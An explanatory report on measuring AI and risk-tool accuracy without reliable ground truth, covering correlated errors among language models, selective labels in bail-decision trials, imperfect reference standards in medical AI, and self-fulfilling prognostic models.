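Multiple-choice tests are better than yes-or-no questions for measuring whether systems make the same mistakes, because two systems that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so errors may become more similar as models improve.

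The overlap was even larger in a test of Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote often produced a different one.

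*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)), by the same formula that reduced the tournament's four AI questions to 1.3. Adding more similar judges would never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. But the "right" answers were the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

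Forecasts show the same tendency. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely has a large error. The Metaculus community's Brier score on these questions was 0.084. If that roughly indicates how unpredictable the questions were, unexpected outcomes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The models' own mistakes would also have to correlate at about 0.5 to bring the overall correlation to 0.77.

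Shared knowledge can't fully explain the similarity. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No knowledge could help them choose, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35.

A voting rule related to the Bayesian truth serum picks the answer that proves more popular than the models predicted. In one test on a small set of very hard questions, picking the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. The rule needs an informed minority that expects to be outvoted, like the people who know that Sydney isn't Australia's capital, and groups of language models rarely contain one.

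Agreement works much better on some problems. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model wrote 12 candidate answers to each question, and the researchers chose among them by consensus across different models. On every benchmark that wasn't already nearly solved, this beat all the other methods that didn't use the correct answers. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it did as well as selection using the correct answers. A wrong answer to such a problem can be almost any number, so models whose mistakes are unrelated seldom agree on one. They are more likely to agree on a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a country has restarted a weapons programme, because only one wrong answer is possible.

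### Proposed remedies

More sophisticated ways of counting votes don't help much. Kohli tried established methods that give more weight to better judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

An evaluator could instead choose models that are less alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that an estimate of how differently models produce their answers predicts how often they fail together. Such an estimate could help an agency choose a panel before it has any outcomes. But since the most accurate models tend to make the most similar mistakes, a more varied panel may be less accurate.

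*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting the answers. This could keep a well-argued minority view from being outvoted, but the evaluator then has to show, as with tradecraft standards, that better-looking reasoning leads to more accurate answers.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) scores a model without comparing it to other models. The method runs one model repeatedly on the same task and on new tasks. If its answers match when the task is the same and differ when the task changes, they carry information about the task. This avoids mistakes shared between models, but a model that is consistently wrong can still get full marks, because reversing every "yes" and "no" would keep all the information.

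The most direct remedy is to include some questions whose answers are known. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate the error rates of every pairing of judge and model. An agency could mix such questions among the unanswerable ones and check whether the answers with the best agreement scores are correct. This would have exposed the 7-billion-parameter expert whose scores favoured wrong answers. The check is less reliable for a secret weapons programme, where every model may have learned from the same mistaken reports and the agency has no similar questions with known answers.

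## Bail recommendations, where detention hides the outcome

Adding questions with known answers helps an evaluator only if the known cases resemble the unknown ones. In bail decisions they often don't, because of selective labels. A court learns how released defendants behave before trial, but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

American judges make bail decisions soon after an arrest, when the defendant is still presumed innocent. Many receive advice from a risk assessment tool, which estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places whose courts use such tools.

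Court records can also look complete when they aren't. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants almost always appear in court because the jail brings them. A model trained on those appearances would rate the defendants judges trusted least as the most likely to appear. Methods for estimating what detained defendants would have done if released all depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

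### A tool that is right about the people released

Suppose a tool uses only defendants' ages and criminal records, while the judge also knows what happened on the night of the arrest. The tool estimates a 10% chance of rearrest for each of 100 defendants and a 40% chance for each of another 100. The judge releases half of the 200. The last column of this invented example shows information that no court could have.

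| Tool's estimate | Released | Rearrested | Detained | Would have been rearrested if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 40% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |

On the released defendants, the tool is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.12. On the detained defendants, its score would be 0.32, worse than predicting 50% for everyone. The judge detained people whose cases looked worse than their records, so the tool's estimates for them were far too low. The worst-case bounds on its score for all 200 defendants are 0.125 and 0.285.

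The error could also go the other way. If a judge detains people for reasons unrelated to risk, such as their manner in court, the people detained may be no more dangerous than those released. A tool that recommended detaining them would be wrong, but the records would not show the error.

If judges relied only on recorded facts, an evaluator could correct for the missing outcomes by giving extra weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones. This fails if judges use facts that aren't in the data. It also fails if they always detain a certain kind of defendant, because then no similar defendants are released. For such cases, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes training the model on the experts' own decisions wherever the experts appear to agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts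 may agree because they share a bias. Shared bias is also the main weakness of scoring language models by agreement.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues described the selective labels problem in 2017 and proposed a way around it. Kleinberg and others applied that method to bail in a 2018 study. Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and the outcomes for those people are known.

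Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 are rearrested. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 are rearrested. The evaluator knows the outcome for all 90 people the lenient judge released, and has the algorithm pick the ten it rates riskiest. If seven of those ten were rearrested, detaining all ten would have left 80 releases and 11 rearrests, three fewer rearrests than the strict judge had with the same number of releases.

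The comparison requires that the two judges see similar defendants and affect rearrests only by releasing or detaining people. If the strict judge also orders more drug tests or monitoring, the two groups of released defendants are no longer comparable. The method also assumes that the ten people whom the lenient judge detained stay in jail, so it never tests the algorithm on them. If the algorithm would have released some of them, nobody knows whether they would have been rearrested.

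### The trial in Dane County

Comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool does not help much either. New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion with a risk tool in 2017, and far fewer people there now await trial in jail. But Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms in prosecution.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial that some of them had run in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing there, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, new criminal activity and new violent crime. A local formula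 turns the scores into a recommendation for one of the two options. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases.

The published results are interim and cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report how many times the judge and the tool agreed.

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Tool hidden from judge | Tool shown to judge |
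|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Release | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Release | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Total** | | **943** | **948** |

Seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30% of cases to 24%. But the judge released 705 people in each group, about three-quarters. The tool therefore changed which people the judge released but hardly how many, so it could improve decisions only if the judge released safer people in place of riskier ones.

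"Release" in this trial means a signature bond, which doesn't guarantee freedom. Some people with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officers or another court want them held, while some people given cash bail pay it and leave. The trial therefore measures unnecessary cash bail, which is only a rough guide to unnecessary detention.

### How the unknown number cancels out

A judge can err by releasing someone who is then rearrested, or by setting cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested after a signature bond. The court sees only the first kind of mistake, so it can't calculate the judge's error rate, either with the tool or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial data are still enough to estimate the difference between those two rates.

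Call a defendant "safe" if a signature bond would not lead to a rearrest. Every safe defendant gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. In each half of the trial, therefore,

safe defendants = correct releases + unnecessary bail.

Nobody knows how many defendants are safe. But because chance alone decided whether the judge saw the tool, the share should be the same in both halves, apart from random variation. The two right-hand sides must then be equal as well:

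correct releases with tool + unnecessary bail with tool = correct releases without + unnecessary bail without.

Rearranging gives

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases).

The court can count correct releases, so it can measure the change in unnecessary bail without identifying anyone who received it. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without tool | With tool | Change |
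|---|---|---|---|
| Released, not rearrested | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Released, rearrested | 190 | 180 | −10 |
| Cash bail, unnecessary | unknown | unknown | −30 |
| Cash bail, would have been rearrested | unknown | unknown | +10 |

If 650 of every 1,000 defendants are safe, the judge sets unnecessary bail for 90 people without the tool (650 − 560) and 60 with it (650 − 590). If 750 are safe, the figures are 190 and 160. Either way, 30 fewer people get unnecessary bail. Together with the ten fewer rearrests, that makes 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants, so the error rate falls by four percentage points. The error rate itself remains unknown, because it falls from 28% to 24% if 650 are safe and from 38% to 34% if 750 are.

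Some people consider one kind of mistake worse than the other. If an unnecessary bail decision is w times as bad as a release that ends in a rearrest, the change in total harm is

change in rearrests after release − w × change in correct releases.

With w = 2, the tool in the example reduces harm by 70 units instead of 40.

The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. A defendant who heard in court that a computer had predicted a new crime might behave differently. The calculation also assumes that recommendations in earlier cases don't influence the judge in later ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible, but a judge who sees the tool's advice in half of all cases might learn its simple rules and apply them in the other half. The two halves would then be more alike, and comparing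 them would understate the tool's effect.

### What the tool did for the judge

In the actual trial, the judge's error rate was about the same with and without the tool. None of the differences in total errors, rearrests after release or unnecessary bail were statistically significant, either overall or for men, women, white and non-white defendants separately.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise, but a simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points. The interim data could easily have missed a modest but worthwhile benefit, such as preventing one mistake in every 30 cases.

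The researchers also looked for the cases where showing the recommendation would help most. The best rule they found shows it only when the defendant has fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime, plus a warning of violence. Compared with never showing the recommendation, this rule would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### Why the tool alone can only be bounded

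A judge decided every case in the trial, but researchers can calculate what the tool would have recommended for each defendant. When the two agree, replacing the judge with the tool would change nothing. When the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, the court knows whether bail would have been unnecessary. But in the first half of the trial, the judge set cash bail for 89 people for whom the tool would have recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one.

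The table shows how the number of mistakes would change if the tool replaced the judge, assuming that a quarter of the 195 people whom only the judge would release were rearrested. That share is in line with the overall rate of new criminal activity in the data.

| Disagreement | People | Change in unnecessary bail | Change in rearrests after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge would release; not rearrested | 146 | +146 | 0 |
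| Only the judge would release; rearrested | 49 | 0 | −49 |
| Only the tool would release; outcome unknown | 89 | −89 to 0 | 0 to +89 |
| **Total** | **284** | **+57 to +146** | **−49 to +40** |

Even if all 89 people with unknown outcomes were safe, the tool would set unnecessary bail for 57 more people than the judge. It could increase or decrease rearrests. Total mistakes among the 943 defendants would rise by between 8 and 186, a range 19 percentage points wide.

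Adding the other half of the trial narrows this range to a width of about 15 points or less. The tool would release about the same share of people in both halves, and the same share of those people should be safe. When the judge saw the tool's advice, 7.4% of defendants got cash bail against its recommendation, compared with 9.4% when the judge did not, so more of the outcomes are visible.

The published results follow the same pattern as the example. The tool alone would set unnecessary bail clearly more often than the judge, while the difference in rearrests after release was generally not significant. Allowing for sampling error, the judge was the better choice if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a rearrest. At every lower ratio the researchers tried, the results did not show whether the judge or the tool was better.

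The same method can evaluate an AI system that no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same inputs as the tool and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the tool, Llama 3 would have set unnecessary bail much more often than the judge, in every group of defendants. The result may not hold for a current model given the full case file, because Llama 3 is several generations old and was given only a few facts about each defendant.

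### When the judge is harsher than the tool

Results for the same tool were quite different in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a similar trial in four counties there. In 52.7% of all cases where judges did not see the tool's advice, the tool recommended release but the judge set cash bail. When judges saw the advice, the share was still 46.1%.

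Bounds like those used in Dane County would be almost useless here. When the comparison depends on unknown outcomes for 46.1% of defendants, the possible differences in error rate can span as much as 92 percentage points. The bounds are narrow only if judges seldom detain people whom the tool would recommend releasing, so the method is least informative about tools that might lead to many more releases.

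Imai and colleagues therefore made the stronger assumption that if two defendants have nearly identical files and only one is released, that person's behaviour can stand in for the other's. Utah judges decide these cases from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files, including the arresting officer's description of the arrest. They used a language model to convert the officers' descriptions into numbers so that they could find similar cases. The assumption is more believable here than in most courts because the judge never heard the defendant speak. It could still fail if the conversion loses a detail that influenced the judge, such as a threat the officer mentioned in passing.

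With this assumption, the researchers could also consider what cash bail achieves. In the Dane County analysis, setting cash bail counts as correct if a signature bond would have led to a rearrest, even if cash bail would have too. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant.

| | Not rearrested if given bail | Rearrested if given bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Not rearrested if released** | Bail is unnecessary | Bail causes the rearrest |
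| **Rearrested if released** | Bail prevents the rearrest | Bail makes no difference |

Each defendant gets only one decision, so nobody can observe which of the four kinds they are. The researchers can still estimate the average value of a set of decisions, provided the total value is a sum of separate terms for what happened and what would have happened under the other decision.

The results then depend on the value assigned to each outcome. The tool made Utah judges more lenient on average, so decisions made with it look better to someone who thinks cash bail does more harm. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Both places used the same risk scores but different formulas for turning them into recommendations, so neither trial can show how the scores would work in a third court.

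### Models that are newer than the trial

A trial takes years, and the developer may have changed the model by the time the results arrive. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) ask what a trial of the old model can show about the new one.

If the new model and an old one make the same prediction for a defendant, the old result indicates what would happen with the new model, after adjusting for how much judges trust each one. If the predictions differ, the researchers assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse result than an incorrect one. Suppose the new model raises an alert about a defendant who would miss court, and the trial's model did not. The result should then be at least as good as in the trial. If the new alert is wrong, the result should be no better than in the trial. Each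 case gets a lower and an upper limit, and averaging these limits across cases gives a range for the new model.

Zhang and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on the Dane County data. The outcome is a score from 0 to 1, with most of the credit given for appearing in court and a small deduction for cash bail.

| New system | Range for its score | True score in the simulation | Width | Width with an earlier method |
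|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk scores, many more alerts | 0.43–0.76 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Retrained model | 0.62–0.74 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| First model, no earlier trial | 0.62–0.76 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The same, with some outcomes hidden | 0.59–0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The ranges are much narrower than the earlier method's and contain the true score every time. But every row except the last assumes that the evaluator knows whether each defendant would have missed court if released without bail, which is the information that selective labels leave out. The last row drops this assumption for defendants who were given bail. Its range still contains the true score, but one simulation is weak evidence that the same would happen in a real court.

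The assumption that correct predictions do no harm is also doubtful for bail. A correct alert may lead a judge to set bail for someone who will miss court with or without it, which adds the harm of bail without preventing the absence. Trial data can sometimes disprove the assumption but can't confirm it.

### When the judge knows more than the record

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) allow the judge's decisions to depend on any facts, including ones missing from the data. They ask whether a court could replace its current algorithm with one that is more accurate for each of two groups, such as Black and white defendants, without widening the gap between the groups' recommended detention rates.

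The method first fills in each missing outcome as if the current algorithm had predicted it correctly. If a rival algorithm is still more accurate, it must be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are.

Suppose the current algorithm recommended detaining all 100 defendants of a certain type, but judges released 60 of them, and 55 of those 60 were not rearrested. Even if all 40 detained people would have been rearrested after release, the algorithm was right about only 45 defendants and wrong about 55, so recommending release for all 100 would have been more accurate. If judges had released only 40, of whom 36 were not rearrested, the algorithm could have been right about as many as 64, and the evaluator could not tell which recommendation was more accurate.

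As with the age-estimation software, an evaluator can sometimes rank two algorithms without knowing how accurate either one is. The theory doesn't cover types of defendant whom judges always detain, since no outcomes exist for them. It is also untested in practice because the researchers are still developing software and applications.

### Arrests are not crimes

Even if a court knew what every detained defendant would have done, it would still lack a reliable record of crime. The Utah trial counts "new criminal activity" when police arrest or cite someone for an offence that could lead to jail. That count omits unreported and unsolved crimes, and it includes arrests of innocent people.

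Policing affects rearrest, the proxy outcome. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, and police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood but only a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A tool perfectly calibrated to rearrests will rate defendants in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate.

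Randomisation doesn't remove the problem, because the method that cancels out the unknown number of safe defendants counts anyone who avoids arrest as safe. Suppose seeing a tool's recommendations leads judges to release 20 more people per 1,000 who will commit crimes, and no more who won't. The tool has caused 20 more mistakes. But if police arrest only a quarter of those 20 people, the trial will count five more mistaken releases and 15 fewer mistaken detentions, so the tool will appear to have reduced mistakes by ten. If the two kinds of mistake have equal weight, releasing more offenders will look like an improvement whenever police catch fewer than half of them.

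De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar gap in child protection, where models help hotline workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The models predict whether a child will be placed in foster care, but a child can be in danger without needing to leave home. An agency that followed such a model closely might neglect families that a visit or other support could have helped.

Records of missed court dates depend less on the police. The Utah trial records a missed date when the court issues a warrant for someone who failed to attend, so few should go undetected. But a judge who sets bail mainly to prevent violence learns little from this measure.

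## Medical AI without a certain diagnosis

A recorded diagnosis can be as unreliable a sign of disease as an arrest is of crime. Many conditions have no error-free test, so the recorded diagnosis comes from a panel of experts, an imperfect test or a code the hospital enters for administration and payment. Developers train medical AI on these diagnoses and score it against them. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call this the first and perhaps most fundamental flaw in the field.

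Doctors in dermatology treat the examination of tissue under a microscope as the gold standard, but even people who examine the same tissue agree only moderately, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025). Pathologists who classify bone marrow cells disagree often enough to change some patients' diagnoses. A majority vote hides this disagreement, so an AI that matches 94% of the majority-vote labels isn't necessarily right about 94% of patients, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out.

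One remedy is to score the AI against the share of experts who made the diagnosis. If three of five experts diagnose cancer, the label is 0.6. This records the disagreement, but it also makes scores look better, as middle values did in the Canadian study.

### A good system marked against a worse one

Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 people have a disease. An AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the reference standard's are both 90%, and the two make mistakes independently.

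| Standard | AI | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Positive | Negative | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Negative | Positive | 95 | 405 | 500 |
| Negative | Negative | 5 | 7,695 | 7,700 |

The evaluator sees only the totals. The standard flags 1,800 people and the AI flags 900 of them, so the AI's measured sensitivity is 50%. Its measured specificity is 94% (7,700 out of 8,200). Half of the people the standard flags are healthy. The AI correctly clears 855 of them, but the evaluator counts these as missed cases.

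The error in measured sensitivity depends on how common the disease is. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, the same AI would have a measured sensitivity of 86%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* also found, in simulations, that evaluators tend to underestimate sensitivity when a disease is rare and specificity when it is common.

The scores improve if the AI and the standard make the same mistakes.

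| Mistakes | AI's true sensitivity and specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 50% | 94% |
| Every AI mistake is also the standard's | 95% | 75% | 99% |
| AI copies the standard | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The least accurate AI could realistically get a perfect score, because developers often train an AI on labels from the same kind of panel or test that is later used to evaluate it. Experts may also see an algorithm's suggestions while they label images. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) examines a set of breast cancer images that experts labelled both with and without such suggestions, so researchers can check how much the suggestions affect the labels.

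A test can look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the reference standard used to judge it. In a hypothetical example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a new test detects 80% of cases but appears to detect 96%. This happens because the reference standard finds only half of all cases, and the new test tends to miss patients that the standard also misses.

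An evaluator who knows the standard's accuracy can correct for its mistakes if those mistakes are independent of the AI's. If a standard with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 1,800 out of 10,000 people, then 1,000 are ill (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 9,000 = 1,800). Only an AI with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would then produce the totals in the first table. But if the standard also makes every mistake the AI makes, the same calculation gives the AI a sensitivity of 151%. That is obviously wrong because sensitivity can't exceed 100%, but a slight overlap in mistakes would produce a believable wrong answer, such as 97%.

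### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

Often nobody knows how accurate the standard is either. Latent class models treat each person's true condition as a hidden variable and estimate the accuracy of all the tests together, including the standard. Dawid and Skene published a model of this kind in 1979 for raters who classify the same cases, and Hui and Walter published one in 1980 for two tests used in two populations.

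The data are simply the number of people with each combination of results. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the general formula. For two tests, the share of people who are positive on both is

π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂),

where π is the share who are ill, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The other combinations have similar formulas.

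Two tests in one hospital leave five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of patients who are ill. Counting patients by their pair of test results gives four numbers but only three independent equations, because the counts must add up to the number of patients. If each test is as accurate in a second hospital as in the first, the second hospital adds three equations and only one unknown, its own share of ill patients. The evaluator then has six equations for six unknowns.

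Suppose the AI and the standard from the earlier example are also used on 10,000 people at a hospital where half are ill.

| | Both positive | Only AI positive | Only standard positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 900 | 500 | 900 | 7,700 |
| Second hospital | 4,300 | 700 | 700 | 4,300 |

If both tests do better than chance, only one set of values produces these counts: 95% accuracy for the AI, 90% for the standard, and illness rates of 10% and 50%. The evaluator has recovered all six numbers without any confirmed diagnoses.

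The formula multiplies the tests' error rates. This assumes conditional independence, meaning that among ill people, and likewise among healthy people, a mistake by one test does not make a mistake by the other more likely. If the standard also makes every mistake the AI makes, the method counts those shared mistakes as correct diagnoses. It then estimates that the AI is about 100% accurate, the standard is 95% accurate and 14% of patients at the first hospital are ill. Estimating the six unknowns uses all six facts, so the evaluator has almost no information left for detecting the problem.

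The assumption that tests err independently of one another often fails because different tests measure the same substance or work better on severe disease, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains. For example, a child with few tuberculosis bacteria may test negative on all three of the usual laboratory tests. Two AI systems trained on the same hospital's diagnoses would probably share mistakes too.

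*Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters. The study compared four signs of pneumonia in the records of 491,681 emergency admissions in Oxfordshire, first assuming that errors in the signs were independent, then allowing errors in the hospital's diagnostic codes to be correlated with errors in the other signs.

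| | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of diagnostic codes | 38.9% | 27.5% |
| Sensitivity of doctors' stated reasons for antibiotics | 73.3% | 59.0% |
| Sensitivity of X-ray and CT reports | 52.7% | 48.5% |
| Sensitivity of vital signs and blood tests | 37.9% | 34.8% |
| Estimated share of admissions with pneumonia | 10.2% | 13.6% |

The second version fits the data much better. If it is right, an AI that detected pneumonia perfectly would appear to be wrong about almost three-quarters of the patients it flagged, because they would have no pneumonia code. But a latent class is only the grouping that best explains the pattern of results, and this one could partly reflect other chest infections that produce similar notes and scans.

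Okkaoglu and colleagues found in simulations that correctly accounting for mistakes that tests share substantially improved the estimates. Common statistical checks don't reliably identify which tests share mistakes, so an evaluator needs to know how each test works. This is difficult when one of the tests is a neural network.

### When only suspicious cases get the test

Some conditions do have a definitive test, but it is too invasive to give to everyone. Verification bias arises when doctors give that test mainly to patients who look ill, and evaluators measure an AI's accuracy only on the patients who were tested. It is the medical form of the selective labels problem in bail decisions.

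*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies AI models for detecting acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Confirming the syndrome requires threading a catheter into the heart's arteries. At one American hospital, doctors did this in 2,437 emergency visits. In another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither a catheter test nor a stress test.

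The researchers trained three models on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on catheterized patients. On untested patients, for whom the outcome was a major cardiovascular event within 30 days, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

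Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. When the ECG looks normal, doctors order the catheter test only if something else worries them, such as severe pain. The following numbers are invented.

| ECG | Patients who are ill | Who gets tested | Ill among tested | Ill among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 60% of the ill, 5% of the healthy | 39% | 2% |
| Abnormal | 25% | 90% of everyone | 25% | 25% |

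A model trained on the tested patients predicts higher risk for those with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. This pattern holds among tested patients but is badly wrong for the untested patients the model is supposed to help find. In the researchers' simulations, giving extra weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients did not prevent the reversal. Weighting worked only when it also used the other information doctors relied on to decide whom to test.

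Choosing a condition that does show on an ECG helped much more. Schubert and colleagues trained more models on data from patients in Chongqing, China, and tested them at the American hospital.

| What the model learned to detect | AUC, catheterized patients | AUC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
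| Unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A developer with data only on catheterized patients would pick the first model, which is almost useless on everyone else. But the columns may differ partly because they use different outcomes. Untested patients can die within 30 days for reasons unrelated to a missed heart condition, and doctors may avoid catheterizing very frail patients.

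### Five ways a medical record can mislead

Guerdan and colleagues use a causal framework to separate the fact a doctor cares about from the proxy outcome in the data, and to trace how past decisions affected each. They list five sources of bias, to which this report adds the medical examples below.

| Source of bias | Medical example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | A hospital records what care cost, not how ill the patient was |
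| Intervention effects | Treated patients recover, so a model learns that people like them were never in danger |
| Selective labels | Only catheterized patients have a confirmed diagnosis |
| Selection bias | Doctors rarely tested one group, so the data contain few of its cases |
| Confounding | A doctor notices that a patient looks grey, treats them for it and doesn't write it down |

In their framework, measurement error can affect any task, while the other four problems arise only when decisions influence outcomes. The ECG case falls somewhere in between, because a catheter test doesn't change whether an artery was blocked but does determine whether the records show it.

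The framework reveals another problem with the algorithm that used patients' costs to measure their need for care. Enrolling someone in a treatment programme can raise their costs while improving their health. A hospital that judged the programme by its effect on costs could conclude that the programme had made patients sicker.

Guerdan and colleagues also suggest testing a proxy by training a model on it and checking whether the predictions match other signs of the same condition. For medical need, those signs could include blood pressure or the number of chronic illnesses. This works only if the other signs don't have the same bias. Hospital visits, for example, would be a poor check on costs as a proxy for medical need, because patients who struggle to get care have fewer visits and lower costs.

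### Forecasts that treatment makes true

Predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital treats only the patients whom a model predicts will live at least six months. But fast-growing tumours, which have the worst prospects, respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most, and their early deaths then appear to confirm the model's predictions.

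Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy doesn't affect six-month survival for slow-growing tumours, but it raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones. The hospital used to treat everyone, and the model trained on its records correctly forecast 70% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The hospital now treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%.

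| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours (forecast 70%) | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours (forecast 40%) | 40% | 20% |
| Survivors out of 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.225 | 0.205 |

Using the model causes 20 additional deaths, yet its discrimination and Brier score both improve because the untreated patients die more predictably, which makes forecasting easier.

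Calibration does get worse in this example, because only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors previously treated everyone or no one, a model calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed any outcomes. Treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients on whom it had no effect.

A harmful model can be perfectly calibrated after deployment if its forecasts were wrong beforehand. Suppose the model had underestimated survival from the start, predicting 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors would have stopped treating them, survival would have fallen to 20%, and the forecasts would have become correct. The same happens if the hospital notices that 40% is now too high and retrains the model on recent patients. The new model predicts 20% and passes every calibration check, but its forecasts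 still lead doctors to withhold treatment that would help these patients.

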